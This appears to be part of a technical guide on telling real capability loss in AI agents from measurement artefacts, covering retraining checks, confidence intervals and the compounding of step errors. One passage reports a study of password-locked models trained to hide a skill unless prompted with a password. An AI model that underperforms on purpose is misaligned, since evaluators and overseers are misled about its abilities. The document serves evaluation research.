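A general reminder can fail even when the agent is capable of changing. In *ContextEcho*, the researchers tried to restore the models' usual tone by repeating the coding session's original goal word for word. Any benefit faded as the scores drifted back towards those of sessions without the reminder. The goal was about the coding task, so repeating it gave little guidance on tone. An operator who restates an instruction without success should first check that it covers the behaviour that changed.

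Supplying a missing fact tests whether information was the problem, but an agent can have all the facts it needs and still fail. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. It had the facts and the plan and could do a single step, but it couldn't repeat that step reliably.

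### Retraining on a few old examples

Brief retraining is the strongest of the six checks when the weights have changed, and researchers used it to demonstrate spurious forgetting. A few examples can be enough. In an earlier paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them on good examples without the password. Four examples worked almost as well as 512, and performance returned close to its unlocked level on every task except writing critiques of code.

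When a weaker model had written the training examples, the retrained model did better than that weaker model but did not regain its own full skill. Partial recovery can therefore reflect poor examples rather than a loss of capability.

Full recovery after retraining doesn't prove that the model had kept the skill, because the retraining may have taught it from scratch. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing recovery of an existing skill from learning a new one. A simpler control is to take a similar model that never had the skill and train it on the same examples. If it learns just as quickly, the recovery is weak evidence that the first model had kept the skill. The retraining data must not include the test questions.

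### How much loss can 200 questions rule out?

Suppose an operator tests an agent in March and again in May. Each test consists of 200 knowledge questions and 200 situations in which a rule applies, all in separate sessions.

| Measure | March | May | Change in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 176 (88%) | 140 (70%) | −18 | −24.5 to −11.5 |
| Knowledge | 184 (92%) | 182 (91%) | −1 | −5.6 to +3.6 |

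If the agent's true rate of following the rule had not changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 100,000 comparisons, so the operator can be confident that the rate has fallen.

The knowledge result is much less certain. With p₁ and p₂ as the two shares and n as the number of questions each time, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The standard error of the measured change is √(0.92 × 0.08/200 + 0.91 × 0.09/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 90% interval, which is the usual one for an equivalence test, extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured change. A loss of almost 6 points is therefore consistent with the data.

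Whether the knowledge is "intact" depends on how large a loss the operator is willing to ignore. If the operator had set a margin of 6 points before the test, they could say that any loss was too small to matter, but the same data would be inconclusive with a margin of 3 points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss when nothing has changed, the operator would need about 1,000 questions in each month.

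Using the same questions both times can reduce that number. Suppose the agent lost six correct answers and gained four. The net change is still two answers out of 200, but the 90% interval narrows to between −3.6 and +1.6 points because so few answers changed. If it lost 16 and gained 14, the interval would be about as wide as in the table. The individual answers are worth checking because more of them can change than the score suggests. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell by 4.5 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

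The operator can still say that adherence fell more than knowledge did. The smallest fall in the interval for adherence is 11.5 points, about twice the largest loss in the interval for knowledge. This comparison applies only to the kind of knowledge the questions cover, and questions that are too easy could miss a loss of harder material.

### Longer tasks fail more often without any drift

An agent can also seem to have become worse because its users have started giving it longer tasks. If it completes each step correctly with probability r, and one mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing a task of H steps is

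success = r^H

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 92% of 8-step tasks (0.99⁸) and 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). An operator who moved from the 8-step tasks to the 100-step ones would see the success rate fall by more than half, even though the agent had not changed.

Long tasks also magnify small changes. If reliability falls from 99% to 98% per step, the success rate drops from 92% to 85% on 8-step tasks and from 37% to 13% on 100-step tasks. A test of short tasks could easily miss a change that users doing long projects notice at once.

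Such losses add up in programming conversations. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), users changed their requirements over eight turns, and 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some previously correct behaviour. A constant risk of about 7% to 17% at each of the seven changes would produce this result.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes were not independent. The more of a model's earlier answers they replaced with wrong ones, the less accurate its later answers became. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. For models without reasoning, the evidence that wrong answers lead to more wrong answers is stronger than any found so far that breaking one rule leads to breaking more.

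### Is it the number of steps or the length of the context?

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compressing a model's history without changing the number of operations made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. Sending all the operations in one message, instead of one per turn, hardly changed the rate of decline. The paper concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

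However, compressing the history also removed some of the model's earlier work, and that missing information may have hurt performance. The models were also old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer ones can be far more reliable on simple steps. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about 99.99% reliability per step.

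The paper's forecasts for longer tasks do not follow from its figures. It reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But multiplying 0.61 across the steps gives about 2% for 8 steps and practically zero for 100.

Averaging over very different tasks might explain the gap. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half of its tasks and 90% of the time on the other half. From the average of about 95%, an operator would predict success on 0.6% of 100-step tasks. The agent would complete about 45% of them, because it would still complete most of those in the easier half. An operator therefore can't use one average reliability to predict success on long tasks.

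The same problem affects a wider debate about whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't answer this question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling risk of failure.

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the same calculations as a complete 24-step task and as the first half of a 48-step task. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The steps were identical, so the longer task must have made them harder.

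A later experiment compared possible reasons for the lower accuracy on the longer task. That task came with longer lists of numbers, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. The longer lists lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, while asking for 48 answers instead of 24 lowered it by only 1.3. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop. So even a small increase in input can lower accuracy, contrary to the conclusion of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. Both studies used artificial tasks, and neither shows which effect is larger in real coding work.

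When an operator's tasks have grown longer, the agent may do worse on even the first few steps simply because more work follows them, so comparing those steps between the old and new tasks is not enough. A fair comparison needs tasks of the same total length, with the same amount of material in the prompt.
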